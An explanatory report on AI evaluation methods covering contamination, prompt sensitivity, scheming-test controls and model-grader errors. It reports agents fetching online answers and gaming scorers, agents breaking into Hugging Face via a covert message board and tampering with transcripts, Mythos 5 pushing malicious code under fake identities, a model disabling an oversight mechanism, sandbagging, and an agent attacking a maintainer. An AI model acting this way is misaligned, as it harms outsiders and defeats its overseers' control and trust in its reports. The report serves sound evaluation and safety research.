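An evaluator may write new security challenges and show them to nobody outside the team, but base each one on a flaw described in a public report that the model was trained on. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination. They consider it endemic in fields such as cybersecurity and law, where the facts behind a question are usually public before anyone writes the question. The evaluator can reduce it by tracking sources and asking questions that no single document answers.

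Suppose an evaluator chooses programs with no reported flaws and asks a model to predict which ones will turn out to have a serious flaw. No source contains the answer yet. A year later, the evaluator gives the same test to a newer model, whose training data include reports of flaws found since then. The newer model can recall answers that the older one had to predict. Controlling the test's sources doesn't prevent this temporal contamination, because the answers appear after those sources were written. To prevent it, the evaluator has to ask each model about outcomes that were still unknown when its training data ended.

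The evaluator then builds new challenges around invented flaws. These challenges still follow the standard competition format, and the model has seen thousands like them, so it may recognise the pattern without analysing the program. This is called distributional contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which models did well on newly written arithmetic problems but often failed when the researchers changed names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. Evaluators can test for distributional contamination by altering the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, or by generating new variants.

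Even if the evaluator generates new variants for every run, a model with a command line can find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination, and no control over training data can prevent it. It occurs in a particular run and depends on what the evaluator's set-up lets the model reach, so the people who wrote the test can't certify that the test is free of it.

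A private test set prevents direct contamination by keeping the questions out of training data. It doesn't address public source material, later discoveries, familiar formats or what a model can access during the test, but it is still worth having. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new government programme that withholds its test data from models in advance. A private set can become less private with use, since anyone who tests a company's model through its website sends the company the questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in this way.

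### How evaluators look for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for passages that match the test. This misses rewordings, which can also inflate scores greatly. In research that Angulo and colleagues cite, training a fairly small model on rephrased test questions raised its score to GPT-4's level. Outsiders also can't run this search for closed models, because they can't see the training data.

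Outsiders can probe the model instead. Test developers sometimes put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files. A model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on the files. Failure to reproduce it shows little, because the model may have learned the answers from a copy without the marker. Other methods use a model's responses to estimate whether it has seen a passage before, but recent research has found that their assumptions about how models memorise text are fragile.

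A date split compares a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests that the model was remembering the earlier ones. But evaluators usually have to take the developer's word for the date, and later rounds of training can blur it. The drop may also occur because the newer questions are harder. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that reformatting the questions can by itself create or remove the drop.

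These checks can detect contamination in a test but can't rule it out. Evaluators of a closed model often have to record direct, derivative or temporal contamination as "unknown".

Evaluators can check for contamination without the training data by comparing a model's scores on original and altered questions. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 40 published hacking challenges, then 40 altered versions with different names, file layouts and secret strings but the same security flaws. The results, again invented, are as follows.

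| | Solved altered version | Failed altered version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved original | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Failed original | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The score falls from 60% to 37.5%. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the evaluator looks at the 13 challenges whose result changed. The model did worse on the altered version of 11 and better on 2. If the alterations made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

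This could easily affect a release decision. If cybersecurity apprentices average 16 out of 40, the model's original score is well above theirs, but its altered score is about the same.

The alterations may also have made the challenges harder. Evaluators can check by running both versions on an older model whose training ended before the challenges came out. If the older model drops only from 10 to 9, the two versions are probably about equally hard, and familiarity is the likelier explanation for the newer model's drop. If the older model drops from 10 to 4, added difficulty could explain much of it. Angulo and colleagues advise evaluators to finalize the alterations before scoring and to treat a gap as evidence, not proof.

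A model that does equally well on both versions may still have seen the answers. The altered challenges contain the same flaws as the originals, so a model that has memorised a public report on each flaw could solve both versions. The comparison is good at detecting reliance on familiar wording and format, but it can miss derivative and temporal contamination.

### Answers that models find during a test

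Acquired contamination is easier to investigate because the evidence is usually in the evaluator's own transcripts. The CAISI search that found GPT-4o crashing a server also found answers that models had acquired. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI counted acquired answers separately from cases where a model tricked the scoring program.

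CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI models reviewed each transcript against a list of known kinds of cheating. CAISI counted a case when the models' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Staff then checked the reported successes by hand. The reviewers became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions, because legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles can look suspicious.

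Agents have found answers both in the test environment and on the web. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to one hacking challenge in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded three times by using an online solution, and the older o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, o3 twice fetched a newer version of the code in which the bug was already fixed.

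These successes made up about 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of the SWE-bench transcripts. Both figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

Rates this low barely change an average score, but they can matter when a claim depends on one success, such as a model being the first to complete a particular attack. Models can also find answers much more often when a whole test is online. CAISI's *Background*, published with these findings, cites work by Scale AI in which models could search the web during tests. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many test datasets, lowered their performance by about 15%. Loopholes also penalise models that follow the rules, because they can score below equally capable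 models that look up the answers.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the changes CAISI made as a result. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, while models in hacking tests can install software and visit a list of approved sites. It didn't cut off hacking tests completely because real attackers use the internet, and a model without documentation or ordinary tools may look less capable than it would be when attackers use it. One of CAISI's old rules had this problem because it barred models from looking up additional information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and inspect it. An evaluator who is too strict about contamination can therefore make a model seem safer than it is.

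### The July 2026 isolation failure

Restricting internet access works only if the model can't get around the restriction. In July 2026, models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages. They used this service as a message board and to reach the internet.

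METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

Impossible tasks in the test contributed to the problem. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks and large computing budgets kept looking for other ways to pass.

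OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI's response included rebuilding the package service, which erased the board. OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents had a new board by 8 July. They attacked Hugging Face from 10 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its models only on 20 July. It had not been running its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests, and it says they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

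Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret strings, so they could derive the string for any task without Hugging Face's data. OpenAI says the method is easy to work out from the benchmark's public code. This was acquired contamination, and the derived strings would have earned full marks. But the agents had read ExploitGym's paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

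Accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that they did so to take test solutions from a production database, and Fortune (2026) likewise wrote that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In its August account, OpenAI called the search for solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents kept attacking after they had the correct strings because of their ideas about the scorer.

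METR's explanation fits the evidence better. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Agents that could already derive every answer also had little reason to steal an answer key, though some may still have been looking for solutions. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and it warns that this model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The motive matters because evaluators can protect answers with better isolation, but they also need to fix the scorer if models are trying to deceive it.

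OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores. METR did not examine the final submissions, and many of the runs it studied stopped abruptly, so its report can't establish whether derived strings raised any score.

The incident also exposed a weakness in transcript review. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. METR judged that more serious tampering would probably have left some intermediate cases to find, but it couldn't rule out tampering that left no trace. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend gathering evidence from outside the run, such as by monitoring network traffic and planting markers in the answer key.

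A single incident with safeguards switched off is weak evidence of how often isolation fails. OpenAI later measured models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's production harness and instructions could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. Evaluators measuring a model's full hacking ability can't rely on that protection, because they remove such safeguards on purpose. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that involve tools.

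### False alarm, false reassurance and memorised knowledge

Contamination raised a false alarm in the 40-challenge example, but on a test of good behaviour it can cause false reassurance. Suppose a developer trains a model on a published set of harmful requests, or on close copies, and the model then refuses 98 out of 100. When evaluators ask for the same help in different words, it refuses only 80. The 98% is accurate for the published requests, but criminals will word theirs differently. Similarly, if the training data includes a published scenario that tests whether a model will deceive its operators, along with discussions of it, the model may learn the approved response without becoming more honest elsewhere. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is sensible, but it is a mistake to measure the result with the training examples.

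Contaminated capability tests can also cause false reassurance when evaluators compare models. A developer may argue that a new model is safe to release because it scores little better than one already on the market. If the older model had memorised much of the test, its inflated score could hide a real improvement in the new one. Contamination can also exaggerate an improvement. In a machine translation study that Angulo and colleagues cite, contamination inflated a larger model's scores about 2.5 times as much as a smaller model's, so a developer could mistake a bigger model's better memorisation for greater skill.

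Memorised dangerous knowledge is still dangerous when it is useful outside the test. Many organisations are slow to repair known flaws, so a model that can recite a working exploit from a public report may help a criminal break into their systems. If the evaluator claims that the model can supply such exploits, recall is the ability in question.

The reply is much weaker when the model has memorised only the test. The secret string from a hacking competition is useless to a criminal, and remembering the solutions to 40 challenges doesn't show that a model could solve a new one. Even useful knowledge may add little danger if a novice could find it as quickly with a search engine.

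If a model with web access looks up an exploit, the test no longer measures whether it can discover new flaws, but a criminal using the model would have it look up exploits too. An evaluator concerned about both new flaws and known exploits could run the test offline to measure discovery, then run it again with web access, blocking only the pages that contain the test's own solutions.

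## Prompt wording and test scenarios

Changing a test's questions can expose contamination, but it can also change the score of a model that was never trained on the originals. Prompt sensitivity is variation in a model's results across wordings that should not matter. Whether a wording should matter depends on the claim being tested. In a test of hacking skill, using "challenge" or "exercise" in the instructions should make no difference. In a refusal test, mentioning a criminal purpose changes the request, so a model that responds differently may be working as intended.

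*POSIX* (2024), which proposed an index of prompt sensitivity, observed that the documents announcing widely used models often didn't mention prompt sensitivity. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a score would change if the prompt were reworded.

### Separating wording from chance

A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can give different results each time. To separate this randomness from the effect of wording, evaluators need to test several wordings and run each one several times. Suppose a team writes its instructions for 40 hacking challenges in four ways and runs the whole test three times with each version. The table shows invented figures for how many challenges the model solved.

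| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 16 | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| C | 9 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 15 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The differences within each row are due to chance. The variances of the four rows are 1, 4, 3 and 1, which average 2.25, so a typical run differs from its wording's average by about 1.5 challenges (the square root of 2.25).

The averages in the last column have a variance of 6.67. Part of that is also chance, because three runs don't fix an average exactly. The team therefore subtracts the run variance divided by the number of runs per wording:

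wording variance = 6.67 − 2.25 / 3 = 5.92

The square root is about 2.4 challenges, so wording matters more here than chance. Four wordings are too few to measure the effect precisely, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 1 to nearly 10 challenges. But if wording made no difference, averages this far apart would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such tests.

If cybersecurity apprentices average 16 on this test, a team that happened to use wording B would report apprentice-level skill, while a team that used wording C would report skill well below that level. More runs of C would not reveal the problem. With twelve runs of one wording, the typical error in estimating the average across wordings is still about 2.5 challenges. With one run of each of twelve wordings, it falls to about 0.8. This assumes that the twelve are a fair sample of the wordings the claim covers, which they may not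 be if one person wrote them all quickly.

### Formatting and rigid scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing formatting details such as spacing and punctuation could greatly change a model's accuracy, even when the meaning of the question stayed the same. The models they tested are long out of date, so the size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest, but their advice to report a range of scores across plausible formats still holds.

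*Flaw or Artifact* (2025) attributed much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording to rigid scoring. Suppose a model picks the right option on 30 of 40 questions under each of two wordings, but answers with just the letter under the first and often writes out the option in full under the second. A scoring program that accepts only the letter might give it 30 under the first wording and 18 under the second, even though the model was equally accurate both times.

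Evaluators can easily check whether scoring caused a gap between two prompt wordings by regrading the same answers with a more tolerant method. If the gap closes, the original scoring was at fault; otherwise, the model did better with one wording. The more tolerant method is often a model grader, which introduces its own errors.

Prompt wording also changes what models do, so scoring can't explain all the error. In April 2026 AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is (how readily it tells people what they want to hear). An evaluator who measures sycophancy with only one style of question could therefore get a misleading result even with perfect grading.

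### Which score to report

Evaluators who test several wordings have to decide how to combine the results. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible set-up for claims about capability and a shared set-up for comparisons between models. It leaves open which set-up to use for tests of propensity, and notes that a harness that supports longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear.

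When measuring a capability, evaluators should use the score from the best prompt, because an attacker will look for a wording that works. In the table above, that score is B's 16, not the overall average of 13. An attacker can also switch wordings between tasks. A model might solve 12 challenges under each of two wordings, but not the same 12, so the number solved under at least one wording is also worth reporting. Evaluators should compare that number with how many challenges the model would solve in the same number of runs with a single wording, because extra attempts alone raise it.

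However, the best prompt's score is biased upwards. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, each giving the model a 30% chance of solving any challenge. The model should solve 12 out of 40 challenges on average with each prompt, but some scores will be higher by chance, and the highest of the ten will average between 16 and 17. A team that reports the highest score will often conclude that the model has reached apprentice level. If the team retests the winning prompt on 40 new challenges, the model will solve only 12 on average.

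Rerunning the best-scoring prompt on the same challenges would remove the luck from its score, but the prompt may still suit those challenges better than others, so the retest needs new ones. The same mistake in a refusal test makes a model look safer than it is, as when a developer tries ten sets of safety instructions and publishes the highest refusal rate. *ProSA* (2024), another study of prompt sensitivity, acknowledged that people could use its findings to produce cherry-picked evaluation reports.

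The result from the best or worst prompt is a poor summary of how a model tends to behave, because most users will never write that prompt. An average weighted by how often each kind of request occurs in real use is a better measure of, for example, how often an AI agent breaks its operator's rules.

| Kind of request | Share of use | Runs with a broken rule | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
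| Ordinary | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Mentions an urgent deadline | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| Demands success at any cost | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |

The weighted average is 0.57%. Testing only ordinary requests would give 0.1%, and a simple average of the three rates would give 10.7%. At a million tasks a day, a model with a 0.57% rate would break a rule 5,700 times, more than half of them on the rarest kind of request. Evaluators should therefore publish the separate rates too, especially because developers have to guess each kind's share of requests before release. The weighted average doesn't apply to misuse, because the attacker chooses the wording.

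A comparison needs the same set of prompts for every model, chosen before anyone sees the results. A single shared prompt may happen to suit one of the models. If model X beats model Y by four challenges under each of three wordings and loses by six under a fourth, its average lead of 1.5 depends heavily on the choice of wordings. Testing also needs to be consistent over time. OpenAI gives the example of METR, which re-evaluated models when it moved its tests to new software, so that the software's effects would not be mistaken for changes in the models.

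### Scenarios that lead the model

Propensity tests often put the model in a story, with a job, a goal and some emails to read. The story can push the model towards the behaviour being tested much more strongly than a change of wording would. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI made this criticism of research on scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and they compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

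Those attempts produced some striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. He also considered that Nim might have produced long strings of signs because it had learned that signing almost at random brought food sooner.

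Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, weak control conditions, and descriptions that assume human-like intentions. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. Saying that the model "schemed" leaves out how far it was following the prompt. Summerfield and colleagues also object to assuming that a model's written reasoning reveals its thoughts, because researchers dispute whether it does.

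Control conditions can test these explanations. Suppose a model disables its monitor in 30 of 100 runs when the prompt says "at all costs" and the monitor obstructs its goal. The evaluators drop the phrase, and the count falls to 4. Most of the behaviour then depends on an instruction that few operators would give. Next, they restore the phrase but change the story so that the monitor no longer obstructs the goal. If the model still disables the monitor in 28 runs, strategy is a poor explanation, because the model gains nothing by disabling it. The model may instead be careless with system settings, which is also a fault.

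The criticism does not apply equally to every study. In one sandbagging experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did better when they ran the test without that warning. The run without the warning is a proper control, although the comparison shows only that the model responds to such a warning when given one.

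The main reply to the criticism is that rare behaviour under pressure can still matter. A transcript of a model blackmailing someone refutes the claim that it never would, however contrived the story, but it can't show how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use. Researchers who go looking for bad behaviour should say so. Anthropic says in an account of its 2026 simulations that it was actively looking for misbehaviour by agents. It also cites a real case involving a very ordinary kind of pressure, having work rejected. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed.

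Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Concern about that risk conflicts with the call for better experiments only when someone uses a dramatic transcript to claim that a behaviour is common or deliberate, or uses the transcript's weakness to claim that there is nothing to worry about.

### The UK AISI incident

An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 raised the same questions, this time with a real victim. In a hacking test, models had to retrieve a hidden string from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, instead turned to a real open-source project on the internet. It submitted malicious code and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target might use. The maintainer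 refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond its scope in 10 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. This rate of about 21% is an unreliable estimate of the model's tendency to exceed the test's scope because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

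The test conditions also pushed the models in this direction. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions also broke the limits. The prompt also encouraged models to keep trying if their first approach failed, which is sensible in a test of what models can do but makes it harder to judge what they tend to do.

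The hardest question was whether Mythos 5 thought it was attacking real people. It had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked them only because it thought they were fictional, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats real people.

### The replay and its control condition

To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model would read before continuing. They first replaced loaded words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the live public internet and that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine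 levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's commands, so no real person was at risk.

The clarifications gave Mythos 5 facts that should have led it not to attack, but they did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Those three are worrying, but the other 22 make the main result more credible, because they show that the model took account of the summary and that the experiment could detect a change in behaviour.

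The replay therefore rules out the simplest excuse, that the model would have stopped if someone had told it the maintainer was real. The attack also continued without the loaded words, so they weren't necessary for it to continue. Because the researchers removed those words from every version, the replay can't show how much they contributed in July.

Other explanations remain possible. The replay began when the attack was already under way, so it tested whether Mythos 5 would stop, not whether it would have started. A model that is told a person is real may also not treat that as true. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 during runs with all 16 clarifications, it said increasingly often, as the attack went on, that the maintainer was simulated. The replay was in fact a simulation, although only 9% of runs included reasoning by Mythos 5 about whether the responses to its commands were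 simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the models separately from the task. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and action. An evaluator might easily have treated the two questions as interchangeable and, depending on which one they asked, concluded that the inconsistency was nearly universal or confined to three Anthropic models.

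The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task shapes its conclusions. Summerfield and colleagues, at the same institute, had warned about this kind of language, but here the researchers made it measurable by listing 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated and counting how often each appeared. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. It gave more bad arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

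All the bad arguments favoured continuing the attack, which the researchers take as further evidence of bias. This part of the case is weaker because the maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was real were more likely to be sound. A reverse test would help, with a simulated target and a task that the model can complete only by treating the target as real. If the bad arguments then favoured treating the target as real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

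One replayed incident can't show how widespread the behaviour is, so the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking scenarios with different details. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Because the details varied, a quirk of the original story is unlikely to have caused the attack. But every scenario began with a record of failed attempts, so the 60% rate describes behaviour under pressure and doesn't predict how often this would happen in everyday use. The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected they were in an alignment test.

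Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said so in July and was wrong. Evaluators can also cause this mistake by misleading the model. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude had better grounds for its mistake than Mythos 5, which had been given 16 clarifications, so the same harmful act would be weaker evidence of a bad tendency in Claude's case.

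## Grading errors by model graders, human graders and answer keys

A scoring program that accepts only one form of answer can mark good work as wrong, so evaluators often replace it with a model grader. Model graders also make mistakes, and the human grades and answer keys that evaluators use to check them contain errors too.

### How a model grader works

The evaluator writes a rubric that describes what to look for and defines each score. In a test of harmful requests, the scale might run from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counted as harmful. A program then sends the grader the rubric, the question and the tested model's answer, sometimes with a correct answer for comparison. The grader returns a verdict, and the program adds it to the total. In other tests, the grader sees two answers and picks the safer one.

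In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade one another's work. About 9.7% of the verdicts had no usable label because the graders had left out fields or filled them in wrongly. If an evaluator lets the program count these verdicts as passes or fails, the score changes without anyone having judged those answers.

### Features that should not affect a verdict

Graders can respond to features of an answer that have nothing to do with its quality. A grader with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears, such as first of two, and one with length bias favours longer answers regardless of content. With authority bias, citing an impressive source changes the grader's verdict even if the source is fake. With apology bias, the grader takes an apology as a sign of safety even when harmful instructions follow it. Self-preference bias, which *A Survey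 on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists as "self-enhancement bias", raises the scores a grader gives its own answers.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured the first four in safety grading. They collected 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and tested 11 graders in two ways. In one test, they paired each answer with an altered copy, for example one with an apology added at the front. The rest of the answer was the same, so the right verdict was a tie. In the other test, they paired answers from different models, altered one model's answers, and measured how much its win rate changed.

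The table shows four of the graders. The first column shows how often the copy with the apology won, minus how often it lost. The other two show changes in win rate. A negative number for position means the grader favoured the second answer.

| Grader | Apology, same answer (%) | Apology, different answers (points) | Position, different answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
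| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated an answer safer when it began with an apology. The effect was much smaller, at 15 points, when the two answers differed in more than the apology, but that could still change which of two similar models looks safer. Fake citations either made an answer less likely to be rated safer or made no difference. Rewriting answers to be longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points.

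These graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting result is that graders that agreed more with human raters were not consistently better at ignoring irrelevant features. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that if most of the safe answers in a human-labelled set contain an apology, a grader can match the human labels by detecting apologies. It will then misgrade answers that apologise but comply anyway.

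### Consistency and correctness

A grader can give the same verdict every time it sees the same answers and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on three general benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5. Yet both scored above 0.95 for reliability on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, so a team that checked them only by rerunning them would have found almost no problem.

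Position bias is avoidable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2 points, and evaluators can cancel much of the bias by showing the grader each pair of answers in both orders. Length bias was negligible in all 21 graders, which fits Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's result and suggests that older warnings about it are out of date.

Agreement with human raters can also mislead, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose 95% of answers are harmless. A grader that calls everything harmless agrees with a perfect rater 95% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

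κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so a grader that always gives the same label scores zero. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that a grader whose raw agreement with human raters was 85% had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. If two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called ties, so disagreement about ties probably explains much of the rest.

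Chance-corrected agreement scores can be low even when a grader is highly consistent, if nearly all its verdicts are the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six graders on answers in six languages. One grader, Command-A, gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time when judging whether answers to one group of requests were refusals, but its chance-corrected score was zero. Almost every verdict was "no", so the data could not show whether Command-A would recognise a refusal. Evaluators should publish the raw agreement rate, the chance-corrected score and how often each verdict occurred.

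The six graders were more reliable on requests about violence and other obvious harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give it. The rubric's only criterion was whether the response was safe, so it is hard to call this a mistake. The evaluator has to define "safe" before anyone can say which grader is right.

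### Graders that accept wrong answers

Jain and colleagues, mostly at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model grade the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, a fault that high overall accuracy can hide.

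Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that accepted exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of invalid feedback would therefore be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. It would mark 94% of the feedback as valid, close to the true 92.5%. If 40% of the feedback had been invalid, the same grader would have marked 88% as valid, when only 60% was. An evaluator who checks a grader on a strong model's work may not discover this fault until they use the grader on a weak model's work.

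Combining graders reduced the largest error but did not eliminate it. The worst single grader misjudged one model's score by 17.6 percentage points. With a majority vote of all 14 graders, the largest error was 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing verdicts. Rejecting feedback whenever four graders objected cut it to 2.8 points.

That rule still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. Its totals were accurate because it wrongly rejected about 4% of all the feedback and wrongly accepted about 5%, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. The rule is good enough for estimating a model's average score, but not for finding the one dangerous answer in a batch. The study covers only one kind of task, and Jain and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to others.

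### Graders in adversarial safety tests

Safety testers often use adversarial prompts, which are meant to get past a model's training to refuse. The responses can look quite different from the text developers used to validate their graders. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models using five methods, and had one grader pick out the responses it considered harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of those responses and judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

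The researchers also tested four other safety graders on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. One grader correctly judged about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

Graders do better in ordinary use than in these results. Another grader had already flagged every response, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The four graders were also fairly small, specialised models, and the best current models may do better. The study is still strong evidence that a grader's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't carry over to adversarial tests.

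Agreement among graders may not be a reliable check on their accuracy. On some kinds of request, the four graders were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. At least three of them were right 30% of the time or less on responses that the other three had all misjudged. Adding similar graders to a panel may therefore only reinforce their shared mistakes.

The chance of a false success rises quickly when testers try a request many times and count it as successful if the grader flags any response. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 100 harmless responses is over 99%. In one of the study's comparisons, a method that relies on many tries ranked first by raw flags but last after the researchers accounted for false flags.

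### Correcting a count for grader errors

Evaluators who know how often a grader errs can correct its total. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and c the share of harmless answers that it passes. The grader then flags

observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

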